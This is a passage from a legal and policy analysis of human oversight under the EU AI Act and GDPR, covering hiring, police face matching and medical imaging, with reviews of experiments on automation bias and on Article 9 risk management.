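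The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, contains an older rule about human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Article 22 has applied since 2018, so it already covers the rejected applicant whom Article 14 of the AI Act will not protect until December 2027.

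Since the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment (Case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023, it has been much harder to argue that a decision falls outside Article 22 simply because a recruiter signs off on the ranking. In that case, a lender had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not count as having decided anything and the lender would usually be unable to explain how the score was calculated.

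If a recruiter interviews the top 20 out of 400 and barely looks at the rest, the employer is drawing strongly on the score, and the same reasoning should apply. The cases differ somewhat, because SCHUFA was a separate agency with its own responsibility, whereas a hiring tool's provider typically works on behalf of the employer, who controls the processing. That probably makes the employer's position worse, because it can't claim that another company made the decision.

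Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning for oversight take cues from the GDPR. The two laws do overlap, and a recruiter who merely approves the ranking is likely to fail under both. But compliance with one does not establish compliance with the other. The automatic rejection tool with a specialist watching might satisfy Article 14 of the Act, but each rejection would still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR. Conversely, a recruiter who gives real weight to references and a phone call takes the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the tool would still breach Article 14 if nobody could interpret its scores correctly.

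The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that affect a person significantly, and in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant can ask the employer what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. The applicant uses this right after the decision, whereas the recruiter has to oversee the tool while it is in use. An employer could write to a rejected applicant, "The tool placed you 312th of 400, and we interviewed the first 20." That may well be an honest explanation of the tool's role, but it also describes a process in which no one oversaw the tool. Article 86 gives the applicant no right to have a person reconsider the application, though the letter would be useful evidence in a complaint under the GDPR or discrimination law.

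### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes the police system. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 gives the reason, which is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for a person. Under the recital, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be a sufficient record of the separate checks.

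The second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. Out of 1,000 false matches, one reviewer working alone would let through 100. If the second reviewer judges independently, they would wrongly confirm 10% of those 100, so only 10 would get past both.

If the colleague repeats the officer's error six times in ten, 60 of the 1,000 false matches get past both, or 6% (0.10 × 0.60). The colleague may be just as careful overall, still missing 100 of the 1,000, but 60 of those are now matches the officer also missed. The colleague therefore catches 40% of the officer's errors, whereas an independent reviewer would catch 90%.

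With face search, two reviewers are fairly likely to make the same mistake. The software returns the faces in the database that most resemble the one in the footage, so false matches are mostly lookalikes. If one reviewer mistakes a lookalike for the person in the footage, the other has a good chance of doing the same. Both may also see the same similarity score. A police force can hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, and the word "separately" seems to require something like this. The force can do little about lookalikes except give both reviewers better images and other information about the person.

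Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches (again an invented figure), two independent reviewers together reject 9.75% of them (1 − 0.95²). The second review takes staff time too, so it is understandable that the legislators allowed exceptions.

The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Public authorities have most reason to use remote identification in these areas, and Article 14 does not define "disproportionate" or limit the exception to urgent cases. Without such a law the rule still applies, so a police force cannot exempt itself because it is short of staff. The rule has no exception outside these areas, so a stadium that searched its camera footage for banned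 fans would always need two reviewers, assuming data protection law allowed the search.

If national law waives the rule, Article 26(10) still provides some protection when police search recorded footage. They may not use the system in an untargeted way, without a link to an offence, a threat or a missing person, and they must document each use in the police file. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exemption will often cover an officer trying to identify someone in burglary footage.

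In a country that waives the two-person rule, police still may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. An arrest would surely count, but a visit to someone's home to ask questions might not, although the two-person rule would have covered it as an "action". One officer mistaking a lookalike for the suspect could therefore be enough to send police to the wrong home.

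### What "effective" means

Much of this depends on what "effectively" means in Article 14(1), which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. It could mean that the provider must make oversight possible by supplying the information and controls that a conscientious overseer would need. Or it could mean that the provider must ensure that overseers do catch the system's dangerous errors. Under the narrower reading, the recruiter who has every control and approves everything in 18 seconds is a problem for the employer alone, while under the broader one the provider may also be in breach.

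The Act's wording gives good support to the narrower reading. Paragraph 1 concerns the system's design and whether people *can* oversee it. Paragraph 2 sets an aim. Paragraph 4 requires that overseers "are enabled" to do certain things, and on automation bias it requires only awareness. When the legislators wanted a particular result, they wrote differently. Paragraph 5 requires measures "such as to ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match. It also makes sense for the provider to be responsible for the tool and the employer for its staff, since the provider doesn't hire the recruiters or set their hours.

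The word "effectively" implies that a set of controls is not enough, since otherwise it would add nothing. Paragraph 2 treats oversight as a way to prevent or minimise risks, and a measure that predictably catches no errors does neither. Paragraph 3 requires measures to match the risks, which is hard to judge without some idea of how much risk the measures remove. The abilities in paragraph 4 exist "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so they are means to effective oversight, and a provider that supplies all five has not necessarily achieved it. Paragraph 4 also refers to overseers who "properly understand" the system and "correctly interpret" its output. The only way to find out whether recruiters interpret a score correctly is to ask them.

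The most natural reading is probably that the system must make effective oversight possible, meaning that suitable people, working in the conditions the provider should expect, can catch enough of the serious errors. The provider would then be responsible for a design with which most competent recruiters fail, but not for one lazy recruiter. Treating every missed error as a breach would make compliance impossible and would fit poorly with the word "minimise". But if buttons and a manual always sufficed, a provider could sell a tool that it knew people were unable to oversee.

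The choice of reading also determines what evidence a provider needs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical evaluations of whether oversight is effective. With a checklist, an assessor would confirm that the ranking tool has an override button, a stop function and instructions that mention automation bias. This takes few resources and suits the narrower reading, but the tool in the example above would pass even though the recruiters approve nearly everything. For an empirical evaluation, the provider might plant wrong scores among realistic applications, give working recruiters the usual time, and count how many of the wrong scores they find. Someone would still have to decide what share is enough, because Article 14 does not specify one.

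Commission guidelines could settle some of this. As amended in 2026, Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both oversight articles. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. The draft classification guidelines of May 2026 still described guidelines on the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers as future work, and none appear to have been published by early December. The amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product laws, but none for those on oversight.

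National authorities can give their own guidance in the meantime. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guideline on Article 14, based on the 2024 text of the Act. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines on classification that even its own guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court is unlikely to rule on what "effectively" means until well after December 2027, when the first providers have to comply with the requirement.

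## What experiments show about human overseers

Article 14 assumes that people with the right information and controls can catch a system's serious errors. In experiments, people catch some errors but miss many, even when they know the system can be wrong, and they also reject much of its correct advice. How well they do depends heavily on the task, their skill and how often the system errs.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

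The experiment closest to the applicant-ranking tool comes from the Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people whom the researchers had already tested, measuring job performance by how many sums an applicant could do in five minutes and reliability as a borrower by how much money the applicant chose to pay back. Each professional made 12 choices and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

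One group decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals gave little weight to either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good, and report that they did not observe automation bias.

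Participants rejected plenty of advice, but the discriminatory advice still affected who they chose. Without AI, professionals favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. They didn't single out the discriminatory advice for rejection, and a slight influence in the same direction on every choice was enough to change the overall result. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The results support this, at least for overseers without guidance on when to override the AI. Participants asked for such guidance in follow-up interviews.

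*BiasLab* (2026), a paper on language models in human resources, cites a study that found a much stronger effect. People who received advice from a race-biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. The Joint Research Centre's participants knew the generic AI was biased, which may have made them warier, though they were just as wary of the fair one.

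Whether an error is harsh or lenient may also affect how well people correct it. In the experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, teachers corrected deliberately inaccurate marks on student work, each labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Their corrections of overly harsh marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the marks were labelled as an AI's, but the label made no clear difference for overly lenient marks. If recruiters behave the same way, they will be most reluctant to correct the AI scores that hurt applicants.

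In real hiring, the right answer may be unknown, because an employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) also points out that an overseer who protects fundamental rights must apply EU non-discrimination law, which depends on context, and is not bound by the provider's statistical measure of fairness. It can therefore be hard to show that a recruiter was wrong to accept a score, let alone that automation bias was the reason.

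### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Errors are easier to establish in medicine, where a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether a reading was right. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the supplied rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for the most experienced. These results show that long experience offers only partial protection, but they don't predict how often radiologists would be misled in a hospital, because the AI was fictitious and its ratings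 were wrong in nearly a third of those 40 cases.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment in which clinicians followed an AI system's wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. This is a concern for any provider of chest-scan software that relies on a warning in its instructions.

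AI advice can still do a lot of good. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI raised readers' performance from 68.9% to 90.0%, on a measure where 50% is chance. Yet when the AI missed an abnormality, readers agreed with it in 70% of cases. Similarly, in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the accuracy of people reading X-ray images rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8)). A hospital may therefore have good reason to buy the software even if its radiologists oversee it badly, and better average results after the purchase are not evidence that oversight works.

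Breast screening allows a more direct comparison, because a second reader often reviews the first reader's work. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reading first found 84.3% of cancers, and a second radiologist's review raised this to 90.7%. When an AI read first, it found 83.6%, and a radiologist's review raised this only to 85.2%. Reviewers did correct many of the AI's false alarms, which raised the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared from 71.5% to 79.5%. The margins of error are wide, and cancer was far more common in the sample than in ordinary screening.

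Radiologists can also disagree with an AI and be right. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the software in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. This is good evidence that skilled readers are usually right when most of them disagree with an AI, but the count leaves out the AI errors that most of them accepted.

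### Face matches and time pressure

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people in the United States whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated algorithm's decision, and then answered again without another look at the faces. They knew the algorithm was right 92.3% of the time.

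The algorithm's verdicts raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done much better by accepting every verdict. They often kept wrong answers when the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, some of them gave up correct answers, and accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% with the two-second limit and by 31% with the ten-second limit. The difference between the two limits could be due to chance, because the algorithm made only two errors under each. Time pressure clearly made people change their answers more often, but the experiment doesn't show whether it made them accept more errors.

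In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used a real algorithm that made no errors on their photographs. They told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in tests, yet none of them reached 100% accuracy. Some participants saw a similarity score and others saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were about equally good at telling faces apart, but those who saw only the verdict leaned further towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Since a false match can send police to the wrong home, showing officers the score looks like an easy improvement.

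Both experiments used members of the public, but this limits their relevance to professionals less than one might expect. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which passport officers did no better than untrained people, although German officers did better in another study. Specialist facial examiners and a few unusually gifted people reliably outperform others. A police force would probably gain more from testing its reviewers' ability than from counting their years of service. Police reviewers also face a harder task than the participants did, because a database search picks out lookalikes, and people tend to struggle with the same pairs of faces as algorithms do.

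### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and its overseer often sees little beyond the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a "silent" defect in the other two. The researchers had explained that the check covered only basic functions, and participants could read, test and change the code as they liked.

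The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so an employer can't find lapses in oversight by asking overseers whether they feel sure. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners 17%, though both groups were small. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

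A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related problem, "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve step after step stop paying attention to what they approve. A recruitment agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and arranges interviews could ask a recruiter for permission dozens of times a day. Each request would look like human oversight in the system's logs.

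### When errors are rare

People are worse at noticing things they seldom see. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed 25% of mismatched pairs of faces when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people reviewed boxes that a model had supposedly drawn around target letters. As the model became more accurate, they accepted more of its false alarms. Improving a system can therefore make its overseer worse at catching its remaining errors.

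Suppose a system is wrong in one case out of 200, which is 20 times rarer than the mismatches in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time. A manager would struggle to tell that reviewer from one who catches half the errors, makes no mistakes of their own, and is right 99.75% of the time.

Testing the reviewer on ordinary work takes a long time because errors are rare. A thousand cases contain about five errors, and if the reviewer catches four, the measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to over 99%. Measuring a true rate of 80% to within ten percentage points requires about 62 errors (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1²), or about 12,400 cases. At three minutes each, that is 620 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work.

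It is also hard to keep reviewers alert when errors are rare. If a system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a reviewer who handles 100 cases a day will see no errors on about 61% of days (0.995¹⁰⁰). If the reviewer catches 80% of errors but wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, 1,000 cases will produce four good corrections and about ten bad ones, and overall accuracy will fall from 99.5% to 98.9%. That may still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a needless override, as with a wrongful arrest. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* makes the more general point that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together.

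Overseers may also lose the skill they need, because they no longer practise the task. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this worry to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the idea that people must step in when automation fails, but automation takes away the experience that would help them do so. One interviewee said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". The risk is plausible, but an experiment that lasts an hour or two cannot measure it.

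### Which remedies help

Giving overseers better explanations has produced disappointing results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The display listed the task's requirements, ticked those the agent had supposedly met, showed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology firm each judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The ticks may have contributed to this higher confidence, because they reflected the agent's own account of its work,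 including its mistakes.

*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, reports another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice at least makes them form their own view, as *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests for face matching. But every participant in the experiment by Hua and colleagues decided first, and they still gave up correct answers when the algorithm was wrong. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who did would have done even worse.

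There is better evidence for planting errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens full of letters for a rare T or O. They added screens that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, this raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the planted targets helped because they made targets seem more common, and that the feedback mattered less. Airport security already does something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

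The improvement did not extend to letters that the researchers never planted. So if an employer planted unfair scores only for applicants with career breaks, its reviewers might get no better at catching unfair scores for applicants with foreign qualifications. Planted errors would still make testing much quicker. If an employer planted an error in one of every 20 cases, it could collect the 62 errors from the earlier calculation in 1,240 cases, which would take 62 hours. It would have to make sure that no real applicant lost a job because of a planted score.

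The effect of training is harder to judge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, than those with error-free advice. The loss on the three affected cases was probably about twice that, since the advice on the other three had no errors. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training evidently did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial had no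 untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an extra aid on 72 AI-trained doctors, again with errors in the chatbot's advice for three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw how accurate the chatbot usually was, plus a traffic-light rating from three other language models for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Much of the improvement may have come from the other models detecting the errors, and less from doctors becoming more vigilant. That distinction hardly matters to a hospital as long as the ratings are good. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a simple warning also made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, though the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical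 task.

Limiting workload would matter most to the recruiter with 18 seconds per application, but the evidence for it is indirect. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but some of the extra time must have gone into making the fix. The face-matching experiment varied the time available, but only between two and ten seconds. An employer that wants to know whether three minutes per application is enough will have to test it.

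### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these participants had less at stake than a working overseer. Mueller and colleagues paid theirs £4.50. They suggest that officials who know the consequences of missing a false identity document might be less inclined to answer "match", but they have no data on this. A radiologist can also look at a patient's earlier scans or ask a colleague. In these respects, the experiments may make human oversight look worse than it is.

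In other respects, the experiments probably make human oversight look better than it would be in practice. The AI made errors far more often than a good product would, and participants knew that researchers were studying their performance. They worked for about an hour, while a recruiter may do the job for years. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained of a lack of feedback on their own and the AI's performance, without which they could not judge how their decisions turned out. Recruiters are unlikely to improve if their employer never tells them which scores were wrong.

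Behaviour also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier behaviour. An experiment that ended early would have missed that return. Similarly, a provider that tests its ranking tool on recruiters in their first week could overestimate or underestimate how much the tool will influence them later.

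### Green's objection and the four conditions

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that they mostly require things people cannot do. Because the policies are written as if people could do them, they make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official if the algorithm harms somebody. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

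This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also sets requirements for data, accuracy and risk management. But the criticism still applies to the risk those measures don't remove. If a provider counts on recruiters to catch the remaining discriminatory scores, and they catch few of them, oversight has made the tool look safer than it is.

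One reply is that oversight sometimes works. The radiologists who contradicted the fracture software were usually right, and The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. On this view, the sensible thing is to find out when overseers succeed. Sterz and colleagues offer an answer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met:

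- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the person understands the system and the situation well enough.
- Self-control: the person is able to decide on a course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person is willing to make the effort that the role requires.

A recruiter with an override button has causal power over the ranking, but lacks epistemic access if they can't tell what a score of 82 means. A recruiter who is exhausted after 300 applications may lack self-control, and one whose bonus depends on filling jobs quickly may lack fitting intentions. Article 14 deals mainly with causal power and epistemic access, which a provider can design for. The other two conditions depend largely on the employer, and Article 26 covers them only loosely by requiring training, authority and support.

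Later studies suggest that all four matter. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, a problem of intentions that no interface would fix. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on oversight of a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. This gives some support to Green's worry about blame, since an organisation can make a person formally responsible for a system without giving them any real way to prevent harm.

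The conditions are less useful as a test. The programmers who missed silent defects could read, run and change the code, and most felt sure they had done the job properly. They presumably lacked epistemic access, but the clearest sign of this is that they missed the defects. Sterz and colleagues accept that how much a person needs to understand varies with context, so somebody still has to decide what is enough in each case and measure whether overseers reach it.

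A 2023 policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW concludes that human oversight needs testing, and that nobody should rely on it where tests show it fails to prevent harm. For example, if recruiters missed most of the discriminatory scores planted in a test, the provider of the ranking tool would have to reduce the discrimination in the tool itself.

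## Risk management and the risk that may remain

Article 9 largely determines whether the provider of the ranking tool must fix discriminatory scoring before relying on recruiters to catch it. It requires providers of high-risk systems to look for risks and reduce them in a set order until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The 2026 amendment did not change its wording.

### A cycle that starts before sale

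The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that lasts as long as the system does. For the ranking tool, the provider would first list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks when recruiters use the tool as intended. It might, for example, mark down career breaks and so disadvantage women. The provider then estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters reading only the top of the list. Once the tool is on sale, the provider adds any risks found through monitoring. The provider adopts measures against the risks, tests them, and repeats the process as the tool and its users change.

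Paragraph 2 requires measures only against the risks identified in its first step, which covers intended use. On its own, this would let a provider study the risk of misuse and do nothing about it. Paragraph 5 prevents this by requiring the provider to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated under paragraph 2.

Paragraph 3 is more troublesome. It limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This sensibly excludes the risk that an employer will refuse to hire anyone over 50, whatever the tool recommends. Taken literally, it also excludes a serious flaw that nobody knows how to fix, so that flaw would never count towards the remaining risk. This is very unlikely to be the intention, and a careful provider would record the flaw anyway. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns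 the Act's requirements into questions for providers, including whether there are foreseeable risks that they cannot reasonably mitigate.

Providers must test a system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The ranking tool's provider might decide in advance that the tool may reject at most 2% more of the suitable applicants with career breaks than of those without. If the test then showed a gap of 9%, the provider could not raise the limit to 10%. But it could still choose a metric at the start that is easy to satisfy. For example, it might check only whether the tool puts forward the same share of male and female applicants. A tool could pass that test and still reject a larger share of the suitable women than of the suitable men, if a larger share of the women who applied were suitable.

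The Joint Research Centre expects the standards to require providers to show through testing that their measures work, and to include people in tests of oversight where necessary. Under such standards, a provider that lists "a recruiter reviews each rejection" as a safeguard would need evidence of how many wrong rejections recruiters catch.

Tests in real workplaces would give better evidence than an hour in a laboratory. The Act already allowed such tests for Annex III systems, and the European Parliament and Council extended the option to products in Section A of Annex I. The chest-scan provider can therefore test its software with working radiologists before selling it, subject to safeguards and medical device law.

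### Fix the tool before relying on the recruiter

Paragraph 5 puts the measures in order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, control the risks that the provider cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

Human oversight belongs mainly to the second and third steps. A function that holds back every rejection until a recruiter confirms it is a control. The sentence "review each score" in the instructions is information, so it belongs to the third step. An override button is harder to classify. The provider has to design it, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate, and it helps only if a recruiter notices an error and uses the button.

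If the tool marks down career breaks because past recruiters did, the provider may be able to correct the training data or change what the model predicts. If either is technically feasible, the provider can't tell recruiters to watch out for career breaks instead. To rely on such a warning, it would have to show that it could not remove the fault, or could not reduce it any further.

How much a provider must spend on reducing risk is less certain. The Commission's 2021 proposal required reduction "as far as possible", and the final text says "technically feasible", which still doesn't mention cost. A provider could argue that measures need only be "appropriate", that paragraph 4 asks for an "appropriate balance", and that the Act also aims to support innovation. On this view, the provider may stop when the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents. That is reasonable if the measure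 would take a year of engineering and spare one applicant a wrong rejection. It is less reasonable when the provider and the employer keep the savings and the applicants bear the harm, because the provider then has a reason to undervalue the harm.

Fixing the tool first also has a practical advantage, because a corrected model is better for every employer that buys it, whereas a recruiter's vigilance varies with skill, workload and how often errors appear. Paragraph 5 requires the provider to consider the likely setting and the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, so the provider may not assume an ideal recruiter with plenty of time.

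Human review is easier to justify where no feasible design would remove the error. For example, a recruiter may know that a small foreign college is excellent, or that a gap in a CV coincides with a war. Human review can also be a sensible stopgap while the provider repairs a fault it discovered after sale.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The Act gives no figure for acceptable residual risk, and it requires the risk to be "judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges. Article 9 binds the provider, so the provider judges first. An authority can disagree later, and the type of conformity assessment determines whether anyone else reviews that judgment before sale. During the negotiations, the Parliament proposed "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The word "reasonably" would have given an authority a clearer way to object, but the final text omits it.

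*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) says the Act's risk levels come from an abstract assessment by the legislators and the Commission. They decided that hiring tools in general are high-risk, but nobody assesses a particular tool until its provider does. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* therefore asks the provider, "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?"

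The European standards bodies have drafted a risk management standard, prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The free pages, which include the contents list, the scope and many of the definitions, show that a provider needs a policy for setting its criteria, separate processes for individual risks and for the overall risk, and a hierarchy of risk controls. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, lists the full draft from €173.40 and gives 11 November 2026 as the end of the German comment period.

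Under the draft, the provider also takes account of the "state of the art", meaning currently and generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. If most hiring tools already correct for career breaks, a provider whose tool doesn't will struggle to call its remaining risk acceptable. But if most tools also fail to correct for them, the provider could argue that its own is no worse than the rest.

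The people who bear the risk have little say in how much risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, suggests that providers consult affected people, including about the criteria for acceptable risk. If consulting them is impossible, it suggests consulting human rights organisations instead. These suggestions are in an annex that only gives guidance, so a provider could follow the standard without consulting the people affected, such as job applicants.

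### Why rights are hard to score

The draft standard, like the Act, defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity. A common method is to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. In an invented example for the police system, an unnecessary visit to somebody's home might score 2 for severity and 4 for probability, which gives 8. A wrongful arrest might score 5 and 1, which gives 5. The method would rank the wrongful arrest as the smaller risk, though few people would agree. The severity scores only put harms in order, so they don't justify treating an arrest as exactly two and a half times as bad as a visit.

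The provider of the chest-scan software can compare medical harms with medical benefits. Doctors can estimate the medical consequences of a missed tumour, and EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer weigh risks against benefits to patients. The provider of the ranking tool has no such common measure for comparing the tool's main benefit to the employer, saving recruiters' time, with its main harm to applicants, unfair rejection.

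A low probability doesn't by itself make a risk acceptable either. An employer that rejects a woman because she is a woman breaks the law, even if it does so only once in 10,000 applications. Indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, depends more on numbers, and an employer can sometimes justify it. The same lost interview can therefore be lawful or violate a right, depending on the reason for it.

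*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the inclusion of fundamental rights a new challenge for conformity assessment bodies. The draft risk standard covers these rights in an annex, which includes a part on setting acceptability criteria for "fundamental rights interferences". Like the consultation advice, the annex is guidance.

Measurement is still useful. A provider can count how often its tool wrongly rejects suitable applicants in each group, and without that count it would be guessing. It should probably set separate limits for separate harms, such as a maximum gap between groups, instead of combining everything into one score. Article 9 supports this because it requires the provider to find both the risk from each hazard and the overall risk acceptable, so the provider can't use high average accuracy to excuse a discriminatory fault.

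### How many wrong rejections reviewers leave behind

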